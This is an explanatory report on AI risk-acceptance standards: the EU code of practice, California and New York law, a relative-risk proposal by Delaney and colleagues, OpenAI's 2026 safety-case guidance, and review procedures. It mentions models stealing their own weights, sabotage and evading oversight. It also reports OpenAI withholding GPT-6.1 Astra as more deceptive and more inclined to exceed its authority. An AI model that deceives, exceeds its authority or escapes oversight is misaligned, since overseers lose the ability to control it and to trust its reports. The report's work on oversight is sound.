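The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets qualitative requirements for accepting a risk. According to Delaney and colleagues, companies that sign the code must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable and give a "detailed justification". They must also describe how they use and secure the model, and must protect against models that steal their own weights or commit sabotage. The provisions Delaney and colleagues quote do not state a maximum probability of harm. Laws in California and New York require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, but set no minimum standard for developers' plans.

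Delaney and his co-authors propose a relative standard for internal use, under which a developer should argue that using the model does not pose meaningfully greater risk than AI systems and other tools that are already public. The developer does not have to estimate the absolute risk, but the accepted risk can grow over time. If each new model were 10 percent riskier than the last public one and then became public itself, the risk would rise by a factor of about 2.6 over ten generations.

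In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents as a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

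According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, the guidelines also call for several senior managers to review the safety case for a training run, and for each to be able to veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert within a set time, training should pause automatically. An auditor could check whether a company follows these rules without knowing the probability of misalignment. But the reviewers still have to decide how much risk to accept, and a veto helps only if they recognise the danger.

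OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release to customers. In each review, OpenAI judges whether its combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. Without a definition of "sufficient", two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still reach different decisions.

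A company can reject a model without setting a numerical limit, as OpenAI did when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its authority, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This comparison gave OpenAI a clear reason to withhold the new model, but it did not establish that the predecessor was safe enough. Zvi thought OpenAI's September guidelines would be a great improvement if fully implemented, but was unsure whether they would be enough. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a joint body for AI safety standards by early 2027.
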